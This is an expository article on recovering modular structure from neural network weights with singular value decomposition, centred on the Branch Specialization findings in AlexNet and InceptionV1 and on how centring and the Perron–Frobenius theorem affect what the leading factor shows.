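# Recovering modular structure in neural network weights by singular value decomposition

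## What is modular structure in a network, and what does singular value decomposition do?

An artificial neural network is a large collection of simple computing elements joined by connections of different strengths. A training procedure adjusts these strengths a little at a time until the network does its task well, but it doesn't produce a plan of the network's parts. A network has modular structure if its elements form groups that are more strongly connected within themselves than to the rest of the network. Singular value decomposition, or SVD, is a standard tool of linear algebra that breaks a table of numbers into a ranked sum of simple patterns. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss and colleagues (2021) applied SVD to connection strengths and argued that groupings exist even in networks whose designers never divided them into parts.

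### Units, layers and weights

The computing elements are *units*, and they sit in *layers*. In the plainest design, a fully connected layer, each unit is a single neuron. It takes the output of every unit in the layer before, multiplies each output by a number (the *weight* of that connection), adds up the products, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not. In symbols, if xᵢ is the output of earlier unit i and Wᵢⱼ is the weight from unit i to later unit j, the output of unit j is

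hⱼ = max(0, Σᵢ xᵢWᵢⱼ + bⱼ)

where bⱼ is a constant that training also adjusts. A positive weight means that activity in the earlier unit excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. A weight near zero means that the earlier unit hardly matters to the later one. All the weights between two adjacent layers therefore fit in one table, W, with a row for each earlier unit and a column for each later unit.

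Networks that process images mostly use convolutional layers. A unit in such a layer is a *channel*, a small detector that the network applies at every position of the image to produce a map of where it responds. A later channel takes its input from a small window of each earlier map, so the connection between two channels is a small grid of numbers, one for each position in the window. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes all these numbers together as a four-dimensional array, with two axes for relative position, one for the input channel and one for the output channel. The grid for a given pair of channels is a two-dimensional slice of this array.

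Such grids can be readable. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a five-by-five grid in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. The grid links an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one of the same orientation, and they found that its strong positive weights trace the shape of the curve.

To make a table with one entry per pair of channels, we have to reduce each pair's grid of weights to a single number. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) sums the absolute values in each grid, and reports much the same results using the square root of the sum of squares. Occasionally this step is unnecessary, as in the second convolutional layer of InceptionV1, where the windows are one position wide and each pair of channels has a single weight.

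A table is useful because there are so many pairs of channels to consider. Two neighbouring layers of InceptionV1 have 256 and 480 channels, which makes 122,880 possible pairs. Researchers usually look at the largest weights and ignore the long tail of small ones, but *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that nobody knows how much the small weights matter.

### Features and feature groups

A *feature* is a property of the input that a unit, or a combination of units, responds to. In the early layers of a vision network the features are simple. The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle and scale, and colour-contrast detectors, which respond where one colour gives way to another. A few layers later, units respond to lines, corners and small curves. After these come curve detectors, which respond most strongly to curves with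 a radius of around 60 pixels. Each curve detector responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

The claim that a unit is a "curve detector" needs evidence, and Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds. In one test they rotated images that made a curve detector respond, and found that its response weakened as that of the detector for the next orientation grew. In another they set the weights by hand, based on their account of how curve detection works, and obtained units that behaved much like the originals.

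A *feature group* is a set of features of the same kind in one layer, such as all the colour detectors or all the curve detectors. People define these groups by looking at what the units respond to, and they choose some of the boundaries for convenience. To check whether a method has recovered "the colour group", researchers compare its output with a list made by hand.

Units and features also don't always match one to one. InceptionV1 has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Elsewhere in the network, one layer has a clean car detector, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mostly detect dogs. These are examples of *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units. Where this happens, no way of sorting the units also sorts the features cleanly.

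### Structural and functional modules

Modularity has no agreed definition. Sun and Guyon (2023) surveyed the field in *Modularity in Deep Learning* and found that the definitions share little beyond the idea that a modular system can be broken into parts. Two definitions matter for reading a network's weights.

A *structural module* is a set of units with strong connections inside the set and weak connections outside it. Filan and colleagues use this definition. It depends only on the learned weights, so one could look for structural modules in a trained network without running it on any images.

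A *functional module* is a set of units that performs an identifiable part of the network's computation. Finding one generally requires running the network. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) took a network that could both add and multiply, froze its weights, and trained a mask that switched off every weight not needed for addition. The remaining weights were the ones the network used to add. They masked individual weights instead of whole units because two functions can use the same unit but different weights. This matters for any method that groups units.

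Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested whether the two kinds of module coincide, so that sets of units with few connections between them compute different things. They used a network small enough to control completely, with two modules of 25 neurons each, dense connections inside each module and only a fraction p of the possible connections between them. Each module received its own image of a handwritten digit. To solve the task, a module had to recognise its own digit and learn roughly one bit about the other, since the right answer depended on whether the two digits were both odd, both even or mixed.

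Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with a standard score, Q, which compares the connections inside modules with those expected from random wiring. For this network Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p)), where p is the fraction of possible cross-connections that exist, so Q can't exceed 0.5. They then measured specialization in several ways, such as training a separate network to identify the digits from each module's activity. Even with Q above 0.4, where p is less than one in nine, the modules specialized only weakly. Specialization rose sharply only as Q approached its maximum. Evidently, a few connections can carry a lot of information between modules. Although this is a toy network, it is a counterexample to the claim that structural modularity guarantees specialization.

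Conversely, a network's units can form functional groups while its weights show them only faintly. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) studied recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back into themselves, on a working-memory task. In the ten successful trials, half of the total, the units' activity separated into groups within about 300 training steps, while the modularity of the weights grew more slowly.

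"Function" is ambiguous. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, grouped the units of small networks first by how they respond to inputs and then by how they affect outputs. The two groupings had little in common. So a structural grouping may fail to match a functional one because the weights are uninformative or because the researcher picked the wrong notion of function.

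### Organisation that nobody built in

Some networks have modules because their designers built them in, either as separate components or as subnetworks with a router that sends each input to one of them. Recovering those modules from the weights would be a useful check on a method, but it wouldn't be a discovery about networks. The more interesting claim concerns modules that nobody built in, where neither the architecture nor the training objective specifies how the units are grouped.

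Single features already meet this standard. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) point out in *Curve Detectors* that training gives InceptionV1 no explicit incentive to form meaningful neurons. The network only has to classify images, yet it develops curve detectors. The corresponding claim about groups of features would be that, for example, colour detectors in one layer connect mainly to colour detectors in the next, although the architecture allows any unit to connect to any other.

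Modular structure that isn't built in still has causes, and these can come close to design. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, trained one undivided network on five arithmetic rules at once, with a penalty on the total size of its weights. The penalty favours fewer connections but doesn't determine which ones, so the experimenters chose the pressure that produced the groups without specifying the groups themselves. They scored how far each important weight served one rule alone. In the deepest of three blocks of weights, the median score reached 0.883 under a strong penalty, against 0.277 with no penalty.

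The layout of inputs and outputs can have a similar effect. Csordás and colleagues had a network perform the same addition on two separate pairs of numbers, with separate input and output units for each pair. The network learned two nearly independent adders rather than one that served both pairs. In the feedforward version, deleting the weights needed for the first pair cut accuracy on that pair to 20% and left accuracy on the second at 94%. No one designed these groups, and they reflect where the data enters and leaves more than what the network computes.

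*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) argues that ordinary training tends not to produce modules, even when the task itself is modular. This is in tension with the claim in *Branch Specialization*. Since a trained network may have no modules, a method for finding groups must be able to return none.

### Singular value decomposition

Take four earlier units, A to D, and four later units, P to S, and write down who connects to whom and how strongly:

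| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| **D** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

There is no need to list sixteen numbers to describe this table. Two patterns will do: A and B connect to P and Q, and, somewhat less strongly, C and D connect to R and S. SVD produces a description of this kind for any table whatever, including large ones whose rows are in no helpful order. It writes the table as

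W = Σₖ σₖuₖvₖᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is one pattern. The *left singular vector* uₖ has one score for each row, which here is an earlier unit, and the *right singular vector* vₖ has one score for each column, which is a later unit. The ᵀ turns vₖ from a column into a row, so uₖvₖᵀ is a table whose entry in row i and column j is i's score times j's score. The *singular value* σₖ is a non-negative number that gives the strength of the pattern. Each singular vector has length one, meaning that the squares of its scores add up to 1, so σₖ alone sets the pattern's overall size.

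In the example, the first pattern has σ₁ = 6 and gives A, B, P and Q a score of about 0.71 each, and everything else zero. The entry for A and P is then 6 × 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 3, which matches the original matrix. The second pattern has σ₂ = 4 and gives the same scores to C, D, R and S, and the two patterns add up to the full matrix.

A pattern can also be seen as a channel for signals. It takes the part of the earlier layer's activity that lies along uₖ, multiplies it by σₖ, and passes the result to the later units in the proportions given by vₖ.

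The patterns come in order of strength, largest σ first. The squares of the singular values add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in the table (here 36 + 16 = 52), so each σₖ² is that pattern's share of the total. The first pattern, the *leading factor*, approximates the table with the least squared error possible for a single pattern. The first two together give the least squared error possible for two patterns, and so on. Embree (2019), in *The Singular Value Decomposition*, counts this property among the main reasons singular value decomposition is important in data analysis.

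The patterns are also *orthogonal*. Multiply the scores in u₁ by the matching scores in u₂, add up the products, and the answer is zero, and the same goes for any other pair of u's or any pair of v's. This follows from taking the strongest pattern first:

1. Choose u₁ and v₁, both of length one, to make u₁ᵀWv₁ as large as possible, and call that largest value σ₁.
2. For a given v₁, the best u₁ points in the direction of Wv₁, so Wv₁ = σ₁u₁. By the same reasoning from the other side, u₁ᵀW = σ₁v₁ᵀ.
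3. Subtract the pattern from the table, leaving R = W − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ. Then Rv₁ = σ₁u₁ − σ₁u₁ = 0, and likewise u₁ᵀR = 0.

The remainder contains nothing in the direction of u₁ or v₁, so its strongest pattern must be at right angles to both. The process repeats until the remainder is zero.

Orthogonality is awkward whenever the blocks in a table overlap. Leskovec and Ghashami (2022), in lecture slides for a Stanford data mining course, use a table of seven viewers' ratings of five films. Four viewers rate only the science fiction films (*The Matrix*, *Alien*, *Serenity*). The other three prefer the romances (*Casablanca*, *Amelie*), but two of them also give *Alien* a few points. The table's singular values are about 12.5, 9.5 and 1.3, and the first two patterns account for more than 99% of the sum of squares.

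The first pattern is mostly science fiction, with small positive scores for the romances. The second gives the romances large scores of one sign and *The Matrix* and *Serenity* small scores of the other. It needs both signs because it must be orthogonal to the first, and two lists of positive scores that overlap are never orthogonal. The third pattern is weak and separates *Alien* from the other two science fiction films. Leskovec and Ghashami call such patterns "concepts". The patterns reflect the genres even though no entry in the table mentions one, but partly as contrasts between films rather than as lists of each genre's members.

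The decomposition is arbitrary in two ways. Reversing every sign in both uₖ and vₖ leaves the pattern unchanged, so negative scores for a group mean nothing by themselves. And when two singular values are equal, their vectors can differ in more than sign. If both blocks in the four-by-four table contained 3s, one decomposition would still give each block its own pattern. Another, equally valid, would have a first pattern that scores all units alike and a second that gives the two blocks scores of opposite sign.

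Like the table of ratings, a table of weights has no labels. Unlike a rating, a weight has a sign as well as a size, and the sign determines whether one unit excites or inhibits another. Looking only at which units are connected ignores the sign, so it is an open question whether the sizes of the weights are enough to show which units belong together.

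## What did the original experiment do, and what did it find?

### A puzzle in AlexNet

*Branch Specialization* starts with AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. AlexNet was too large for one graphics card, so Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, put half of the channels on each of two cards and let the cards exchange data only at certain layers. The first convolutional layer has 96 channels, 48 per card. Each of the 256 channels in the second layer takes input only from the 48 first-layer channels on its own card, and the two halves rejoin at the third layer. Each half is a *branch*, a part of a network whose units receive no input from the parallel parts until the branches rejoin.

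After training, the first-layer filters on one GPU mostly ignored colour, while those on the other were mostly colour-specific. Both halves of the network received the same full-colour images, and nothing in the design reserved colour for either. Krizhevsky and colleagues saw this division in every run, regardless of the random starting weights, though the GPUs could swap roles. They attributed it to the restricted connections between the GPUs but did not explain it further.

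Voss and colleagues describe the two groups as black-and-white Gabor filters and low-frequency colour detectors, where frequency means how finely a pattern varies across the image. They report that the same division reappears in retrained versions of AlexNet, in other architectures whose first few layers are split in two, and in such split models trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet. They don't give the number of runs or any measure of how cleanly the groups separated. AlexNet also splits its later layers between the cards, but there they found only dozens of small clusters, which they concede are hard to tell from noise.

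### Colour and curves in InceptionV1

InceptionV1 has clearer cases. Its first three convolutional layers are undivided, and nine blocks follow them. Each block has four parallel branches whose outputs rejoin at the end. The branches differ in number of units and window width. Voss and colleagues looked at the branch with five-by-five windows, which has a small share of each block's units, and counted features in the first two blocks, mixed3a and mixed3b.

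| Layer | Units in the layer | Units in the 5×5 branch | Feature group | Members in the 5×5 branch | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mixed3a | 256 | 32 | Black-and-white versus colour detectors | 9 of 9 | 1.1 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 96 | Curve-related features | 30 of 30 | 6 |

A black-and-white versus colour detector responds to whether a patch of the image has any colour. The curve-related features include plain curves, double curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. The same branch of mixed3b also has disproportionately many boundary, eye and fur detectors, many of which use the same components as curves. In the next block, mixed4a, the 5×5 branch seems to have more features for complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry, but the team couldn't confirm this by counting because they had no full list of that layer's features.

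Voss and colleagues put the probability of the mixed3a count arising by chance below 1 in 10⁸, and that of the mixed3b count below 1 in 10²⁰. One gets such figures by supposing that each feature takes a random place in its layer. For the nine detectors in mixed3a, the probability is

(32/256) × (31/255) × … × (24/248) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁹

and the corresponding product for the thirty curve-related features is about 2 × 10⁻²³. Hand-made feature groups leave some room for bias. In Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, several of the same researchers acknowledge that many units received only a few minutes of inspection. But a few misfiled units wouldn't rescue odds like these, and neither would the freedom to choose which branch and which feature group to count. Random placement is not a live explanation.

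It is less clear why the features ended up there. Voss and colleagues acknowledge that window width is a confounder, because the 5×5 branches have wider windows than their neighbours and a wide window may suit some features better. They respond that mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent, work at the same scale and contain fairly similar features. If width alone decided where features go, one would expect curves in the 5×5 branch of mixed3a and colour in that of mixed3b, and they found neither. This is a good reason to think that width isn't the only factor, though it doesn't rule out some influence.

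The architecture suggests another possible explanation for the grouping, which the article doesn't discuss. In the definition of InceptionV1 in Google's machine-learning library, TensorFlow (2016), each of these branches starts with a narrow layer. In mixed3b this layer compresses 256 incoming channels into 32, and all 96 units of the branch take their input from those 32. Curve detectors for different orientations could share these channels, so training might group the detectors in one branch because that requires fewer channels, even if an undivided layer would have no such grouping.

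The TensorFlow version would also allow a cleaner test of window width, because its "5×5" branches actually use 3×3 windows, the same as the larger branches beside them. If curve detectors still gathered in the smaller branch, window width couldn't be the reason. Voss and colleagues used this version for their decomposition, but they don't report feature counts for it.

Li and Deza (2021), in *What Matters in Branch Specialization?*, varied the branches directly in a small, controlled setting. Their networks took images of single Gabor patterns and had to output each pattern's angle and average colour. One branch was convolutional, which suits detecting edges, and the other was fully connected, which suits averaging. In all ten training runs, the convolutional branch handled the angle task and the fully connected branch handled the colour task. Switching off the fully connected branch left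 the mean squared error on angle at 0.0074, while switching off the convolutional branch raised it to 0.3367, as high as with both off.

A branch's design can therefore determine what it specializes in, but branches with identical designs can specialize too. When Li and Deza used two identical convolutional branches, with angle and size as the tasks, each task still depended more on one branch than the other, although the separation was less complete. Specialization also depended on the training schedule. When training switched between the two tasks every ten passes through the data, instead of presenting both together, both branches contributed to both tasks.

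### Branches and superposition

Counting units misses features that superposition spreads across several units. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents a layer's activity as a combination of many candidate features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature it finds can involve units from several branches.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, first trained an autoencoder on only the 5×5 branch of mixed3b, assuming that a feature would stay within one branch. But in a later autoencoder trained on the whole layer, no feature lay entirely in the 5×5 branch. The most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight there, some had almost none, and many appeared to be spread across branches. The concentrated features were disproportionately curve detectors. The curve result therefore holds for features only as a strong tendency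 among some of them, and "all 30 of 30" describes units, not everything the layer represents.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the approach to the next five layers, mixed4a to mixed4e, using autoencoders that keep only the 32 most active features at each position. The 5×5 branch of mixed4a specialised in complex geometric shapes, as Voss and colleagues had suspected. The 5×5 branch specialised mostly in animals in particular poses or positions in mixed4b and mixed4c, and in particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour features in mixed4d tended to appear in the 1×1 branch. Bozoukov concludes that branches with the same window width tend to specialise in similar things across layers. If that holds, width matters more than the comparison of mixed3a with mixed3b suggested.

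Bozoukov gives examples without a chance baseline, so it is hard to judge how concentrated these features are. One feature in mixed4c counts as specialised because about 40% of its "norm" lies in the 5×5 branch, which has 64 of the layer's 512 units. The norm is the length of the list of numbers giving how far each unit takes part in the feature. A feature spread evenly over all 512 units would have 12.5% of its squared length in that branch, or about 35% of its length. The mixed4c feature is therefore about three times as concentrated as chance if the 40% refers to squared length, but barely above chance if it refers to length.

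All of this evidence comes from networks whose designers built the branches in. Bozoukov, Gorton, and Li and Deza did not decompose the weights of undivided layers, so they did not test the SVD claim.

### Why would the same split keep coming back?

Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop. Suppose the first layer of one branch happens to start with slightly more colour features than that of the other. The second layer of that branch can then build colour features more easily than anything else, so training pushes it towards colour. This makes the colour features in the first layer more useful, and training strengthens them. They also reason that if a network has to be split into pieces that can't exchange much information, it makes sense to keep similar features together, since they probably need to share the most. They present the loop as an intuition and report no measurements of it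 during training.

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, later gave a mathematical account of a related effect. They studied networks made of M identical branches, each a complete small network, whose outputs add up to the final output f. If L is the error on an example, vₖ the output of branch k and wₖ a weight in that branch, then the slope of the error, which determines how training changes the weight, is a product of two factors:

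∂L/∂wₖ = (∂vₖ/∂wₖ)ᵀ · (dL/df)

The first factor depends only on the branch. The second is the same for every branch and is zero whenever the network as a whole already gets the example right. So once one branch handles part of the task, training does little to make the others learn it.

Brokman and Gilboa trained 16 identical branches to classify small photographs and found that some branches specialized in certain classes or views. One was most confident on close-ups of the heads of horses, deer and large birds, and another on views of the same animals' whole bodies. Other branches produced almost no output. In a toy problem with single-neuron branches, the number of active branches hardly changed as they added more. Their explanation of why the arrangement is stable relies on the conjecture that, at the end of training, the branch's own factor is close to zero for most weights and examples.

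This explains why branches don't duplicate one another's work. But neither this nor the feedback loop explains why AlexNet divides the same way in every run. A process that amplifies chance differences should produce different divisions in different runs, unless something favours a particular division from the start.

Voss and colleagues' central proposal is that branching reveals a division already present in ordinary networks. Branched and undivided networks develop many of the same features, such as Gabor filters and colour detectors in the first layer. If the features are the same, the weights between them presumably are too. Perhaps the first two layers of an ordinary network already contain two subgraphs, one for colour and one for black-and-white, with relatively small weights between them. When someone trains a network with two branches, these subgraphs would then "latch onto" the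 branches.

Decomposing an undivided network's weights can test the claim that such networks contain the subgraphs, but not the claim that these subgraphs determine how branches specialise.

### The decomposition

Voss and colleagues used two networks whose first two convolutional layers have no branches: the TensorFlow version of InceptionV1, trained on ImageNet, and an InceptionV1 trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. For each, they took the absolute values of the weights between these two layers and applied SVD to the resulting *magnitude matrix*, |W|.

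In the TensorFlow version, the first layer has 64 channels with seven-by-seven windows, and the second has 64 channels with one-by-one windows. A pooling step between them keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood, but it doesn't mix channels. Because the second layer's windows are one-by-one, each pair of channels has a single weight, as in the original InceptionV1, and |W| is a 64-by-64 table. The result therefore can't depend on how a grid of weights is reduced to one number. The same experiment on an undivided AlexNet would require choosing a way to do that, because its second layer has five-by-five windows.

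Voss and colleagues dropped the signs of the weights because they wanted to know which units connect to which, regardless of whether the connection excites or inhibits. For example, *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* describes a black-and-white detector in mixed3a, a slightly later layer, that gets nearly all its large weights from colour features. Almost all of those weights are negative, so the detector responds when colour is absent. It is closely linked to the colour units in |W|, but would look like their opposite if the signs were kept.

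They then drew a map of each layer, placing each first-layer unit by its scores in the first two left singular vectors and each second-layer unit by its scores in the first two right singular vectors. Units that lie close together tend to connect to similar units in the other layer. At each point they placed an image of the pattern that the unit responds to, so the reader can see what changes along each axis.

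Along the leading factor, numbered 0, colour features separate from black-and-white ones. AlexNet's branches divide features the same way, but here the division appears in layers without branches, and in both networks. Along the second factor, the units seem to vary by frequency. The axes are labelled "color?" and "frequency?", including the question marks, and people judged both names by looking at the pictures.

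Li and Deza stated the result more firmly than the labels do, writing in the same year that Voss and colleagues "showed" that branching occurs implicitly in networks without explicit branches. The article's introduction also states it more firmly than the figure does, describing branches as "simply reifying structures that otherwise exist". The direct evidence for undivided networks is a pair of maps for each of two networks, both natural-image classifiers with nearly the same architecture.

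### The four-branch prediction

Voss and colleagues predicted that a layer with more than two branches might divide by frequency as well as colour, if colour is the main way in which units differ in their connections and frequency comes next. To check this, they built a small ImageNet model with the first layer in four branches and the rest roughly following InceptionV1. They describe the branches as high-frequency black-and-white, mid-frequency mostly black-and-white, mid-frequency colour, and low-frequency colour. They say the prediction "seems like it may be true".

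The result has some evidential value because a pattern in the weights of one network matches a pattern in the branches of another. The match could easily have failed if, for example, the four branches had divided the filters by orientation. But frequency and colour aren't independent in first layers like these, where Gabor filters tend to be fine-grained and colour detectors coarse. No branch is high-frequency and colour, or low-frequency and black-and-white, so a single scale from fine black-and-white to coarse colour describes most of the outcome. Only the two middle branches separate the two properties, since they have similar frequencies but differ in colour.

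Colour and frequency are also the most obvious ways in which first-layer filters differ, so almost any pressure to keep similar filters together might sort them by these properties, whether or not an undivided network has corresponding subgraphs. The article shows one such model and reports neither filter counts for each branch nor repeated training runs.

### What the article leaves out

The maps come without singular values, so they can't show how separate the groups are. For example, two tables could each have two groups of earlier units and two matching groups of later units, with two units in each group. In both tables, every connection within a matching pair of groups has strength 3. Connections across groups have strength 0.1 in the first table and 2 in the second. The first table is nearly two separate networks and the second is barely modular, but their first two patterns have the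 same singular vectors, so their maps would be identical. Only the singular values differ, at 6.2 and 5.8 for the first table and 10 and 2 for the second. A map of singular vectors therefore doesn't test the part of the hypothesis about small weights between two subgraphs.

The article gives no numerical score for how well the leading factor separates colour from black-and-white, such as a correlation between each unit's position and its sensitivity to colour. It also has no null model, a randomised version of the weights that would show what the method produces when there is no modular structure.

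The article also doesn't report a decomposition for any deeper pair of layers. The third convolutional layer of InceptionV1 is undivided too, so the same question applies to the weights between the second and third layers, though each three-by-three grid of weights would first have to be reduced to one number. The article's most striking count is the thirty curve-related features in mixed3b, but it gives no corresponding SVD evidence.

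*Branch Specialization* says the source for its text and diagrams is on GitHub, but it links no notebook or script for the decomposition. The calculation is small enough for anyone with the trained weights to repeat, but it is unclear whether it included *centring*, which means subtracting each column's average from that column. The main text describes SVD of the absolute weights and doesn't mention centring. However, the credits attribute the work to Chris Olah as "weight PCA", and PCA (principal component analysis), which is closely related to SVD, normally begins with centring. Centring affects how to read the axis labelled "color?", because without it the leading factor of a table of magnitudes can't place two groups on opposite sides of zero.

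## How does the decomposition turn connection strengths into groups?

Centring is the second of the method's five steps:

1. Build the magnitude matrix |W| from the weights between two adjacent layers.
2. Decide whether to centre it. The simplest version subtracts the overall average from every entry. PCA subtracts each column's average, and a third version removes the row averages too.
3. Decompose the result by SVD and keep the first few factors.
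4. Map the units of each layer by their scores in the leading singular vectors.
5. Look for groups on the maps, by eye or with an algorithm such as k-means, which places k centres among the points and assigns each point to its nearest centre.

### Why units with the same partners land together

Each pair of singular vectors satisfies |W|vₖ = σₖuₖ, so the score of earlier unit i in factor k is

uₖ(i) = (1/σₖ) Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ| vₖ(j)

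The only term in this formula specific to unit i is row i of |W|. Two units with identical rows therefore get identical scores in every factor of non-zero strength, which puts them at the same point. If their rows differ, their scores in factor k differ by at most the length of that difference divided by σₖ. Weak factors have a small σₖ, so dividing by it can magnify trivial differences. The same reasoning applies to the later units, with columns in place of rows.

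Two units that share a point on a two-factor map may still have different connections, because they can differ in the third factor. Units with the same partners can also land apart. Without centring, halving every weight in a unit's row moves its point halfway towards the origin, so units with the same relative weights but different overall strengths lie along a line through the origin.

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, call such lines "radial streaks", a phrase from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 1947 Thurstone judged a map worth interpreting if most points lay on the streaks or near the origin. He was unconvinced by points spread evenly over a disc, wherever the axes were drawn. On an uncentred map, then, a unit's direction from the origin is a better guide to which units it belongs with than its distance from other units.

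### Two groups of equal strength

Suppose that each layer has two groups of two units, with strength 0.9 inside matching groups and 0.1 across:

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **B** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **C** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **D** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The singular values are 2.0, 1.6, 0 and 0. In the first factor, every unit scores 0.5. In the second factor, A, B, P and Q score 0.5, while C, D, R and S score −0.5. On the map of the earlier layer, A and B are both at (0.5, 0.5), and C and D are both at (0.5, −0.5).

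The first factor contributes 2.0 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 to every entry, which is the overall average. The second adds 1.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.4 where the two units' scores have the same sign and subtracts 0.4 where they have opposite signs. The sums are the original strengths, 0.9 and 0.1. We can also use the signs to match groups across layers, because an earlier and a later unit with the same sign in the second factor have a stronger connection than average.

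Subtracting the overall average of 0.5 from every entry leaves a table containing only 0.4 and −0.4. SVD then finds a single factor, the old second factor, with strength 1.6. Centring has removed the uninformative factor, so the first factor is now the one that separates the groups. The other two kinds of centring give the same result here, because every row and column also averages 0.5.

*Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) covers the general case of subtracting averages along one side of a table. If the leading vector points exactly along the vector of averages, centring removes that factor, and the others each move up one place with their strengths unchanged. In real tables the two directions are only "almost" the same, so the later factors can also change a little.

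There is no general rule that centring is better. *An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (Honeine, 2014) treats the choice as an open question. Rohe and Zeng recommend centring when units can belong to several groups to different degrees, and advise against it when every unit belongs to exactly one group.

### What the leading factor measures without centring

The Perron–Frobenius theorem explains why all the scores in the first factor had the same sign. It states that a square table of positive numbers has a single largest eigenvalue, and that the entries of the corresponding eigenvector all have the same sign. (An eigenvector is a vector that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor.) Oskar Perron proved this in 1907, and Georg Frobenius extended it to many tables containing zeros in 1912.

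The theorem applies to SVD because the left singular vectors of |W| are eigenvectors of the square table |W||W|ᵀ, and the right ones are eigenvectors of |W|ᵀ|W|. If every entry of |W| is positive, so is every entry of both products. The result also follows directly from the fact that the leading pair u₁ and v₁ makes u₁ᵀ|W|v₁ as large as possible. Since |W| has no negative entries, mixing signs in the scores could only lower that total.

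Every later vector must be orthogonal to the leading one, so it has both positive and negative entries, and each later factor therefore contrasts some units with others. Honeine points out that the theorem no longer holds after centring, which introduces negative entries. The leading factor can then be a contrast too.

Without centring, a unit's leading score is a weighted sum of its connection strengths, in which well-connected partners count for more. Jon Kleinberg used the same calculation to rank web pages. Lempel and Moran (2000) describe his method in *The stochastic approach for link-structure analysis (SALSA) and the TKC effect*. A page scores well as a "hub" if it links to good "authorities", and as an authority if good hubs link to it. These scores are the leading singular vectors of the table of links. They rank pages by how well connected they are, which is a different task from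 dividing them into groups.

In *SCORE+ for Network Community Detection*, Jin, Ke and Luo (2018) report results for a network of 1,222 weblogs in two known communities, where each blog has between 1 and 351 links. Clustering the blogs directly by their leading vectors put 437 of them in the wrong community, because it tended to sort them by number of links rather than by community. Dividing each blog's second score by its first reduced the errors to 58. On a map of the two scores, this division keeps only a point's direction from the origin.

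### When the leading factor does separate groups

The leading factor can still separate groups if one is stronger than the other. If the same four-by-four arrangement has connection strengths of 0.9 inside the first group, 0.5 inside the second and 0.05 across groups, the singular values become about 1.81, 0.99, 0 and 0. In the leading factor, A, B, P and Q score about 0.70, and C, D, R and S score about 0.09. All the scores are positive, as the theorem requires, but the two groups' scores are far apart.

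The difference in strength doesn't need to be this large. If the second group had inside strength 0.8, the leading scores would be about 0.65 and 0.27. The separation depends on how the difference between the groups compares with the connections across them. Size also matters, because a block with a rows, b columns and equal entries s has a singular value of s√(ab) by itself. A large group with moderate weights can therefore outrank a small one with strong weights.

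The leading factor in *Branch Specialization* could therefore separate colour from black-and-white units in two ways. If Voss and colleagues didn't centre |W|, the two groups must differ in overall connection strength, with one scoring high on the factor and the other low. If they did centre it, the groups could be equally strong and have scores on opposite sides of zero. The article's credits mention PCA, which favours the second explanation but doesn't confirm it.

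Neither explanation guarantees that there are two groups. Suppose that the average strengths are as follows, with two units of each kind in each layer:

| | Later colour units | Later black-and-white units |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier colour units** | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **Earlier black-and-white units** | 0.3 | 0.1 |

If every weight equals the average for its kind, the leading factor has strength 2.0 and gives colour units a score of 0.67 and black-and-white units a score of 0.22 in both layers. These scores clearly separate the two types of unit, but only because colour units have larger weights. The black-and-white units do not form a group, since those in the earlier layer connect more strongly to the later colour units than to the later black-and-white ones.

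Centring doesn't solve this problem. Removing both the row and column averages leaves 0.1 for pairs of the same kind and −0.1 for mixed pairs, so the map looks like that of two equal groups. The second singular value before centring does distinguish the two cases, since it is zero here and 0.99 in the earlier example with two real groups. Dividing the weights by each unit's total strength before the decomposition would also distinguish them. The colour axis is therefore good evidence that colour and black-and-white units connect differently, but weaker evidence that they form two subgraphs.

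In an extreme case, the leading factor picks out a single unit and the units connected to it. *Localization and centrality in networks* (2014) analyses a random network with one added hub. Once the hub has more than c(c + 1) connections, where c is the average number, the leading eigenvector concentrates on the hub and its neighbours, and all other scores are near zero. *Eigenvector localization in real networks and its implications for epidemic spreading* (2018) finds similar concentration in real networks, sometimes around a hub and sometimes on a dense core.

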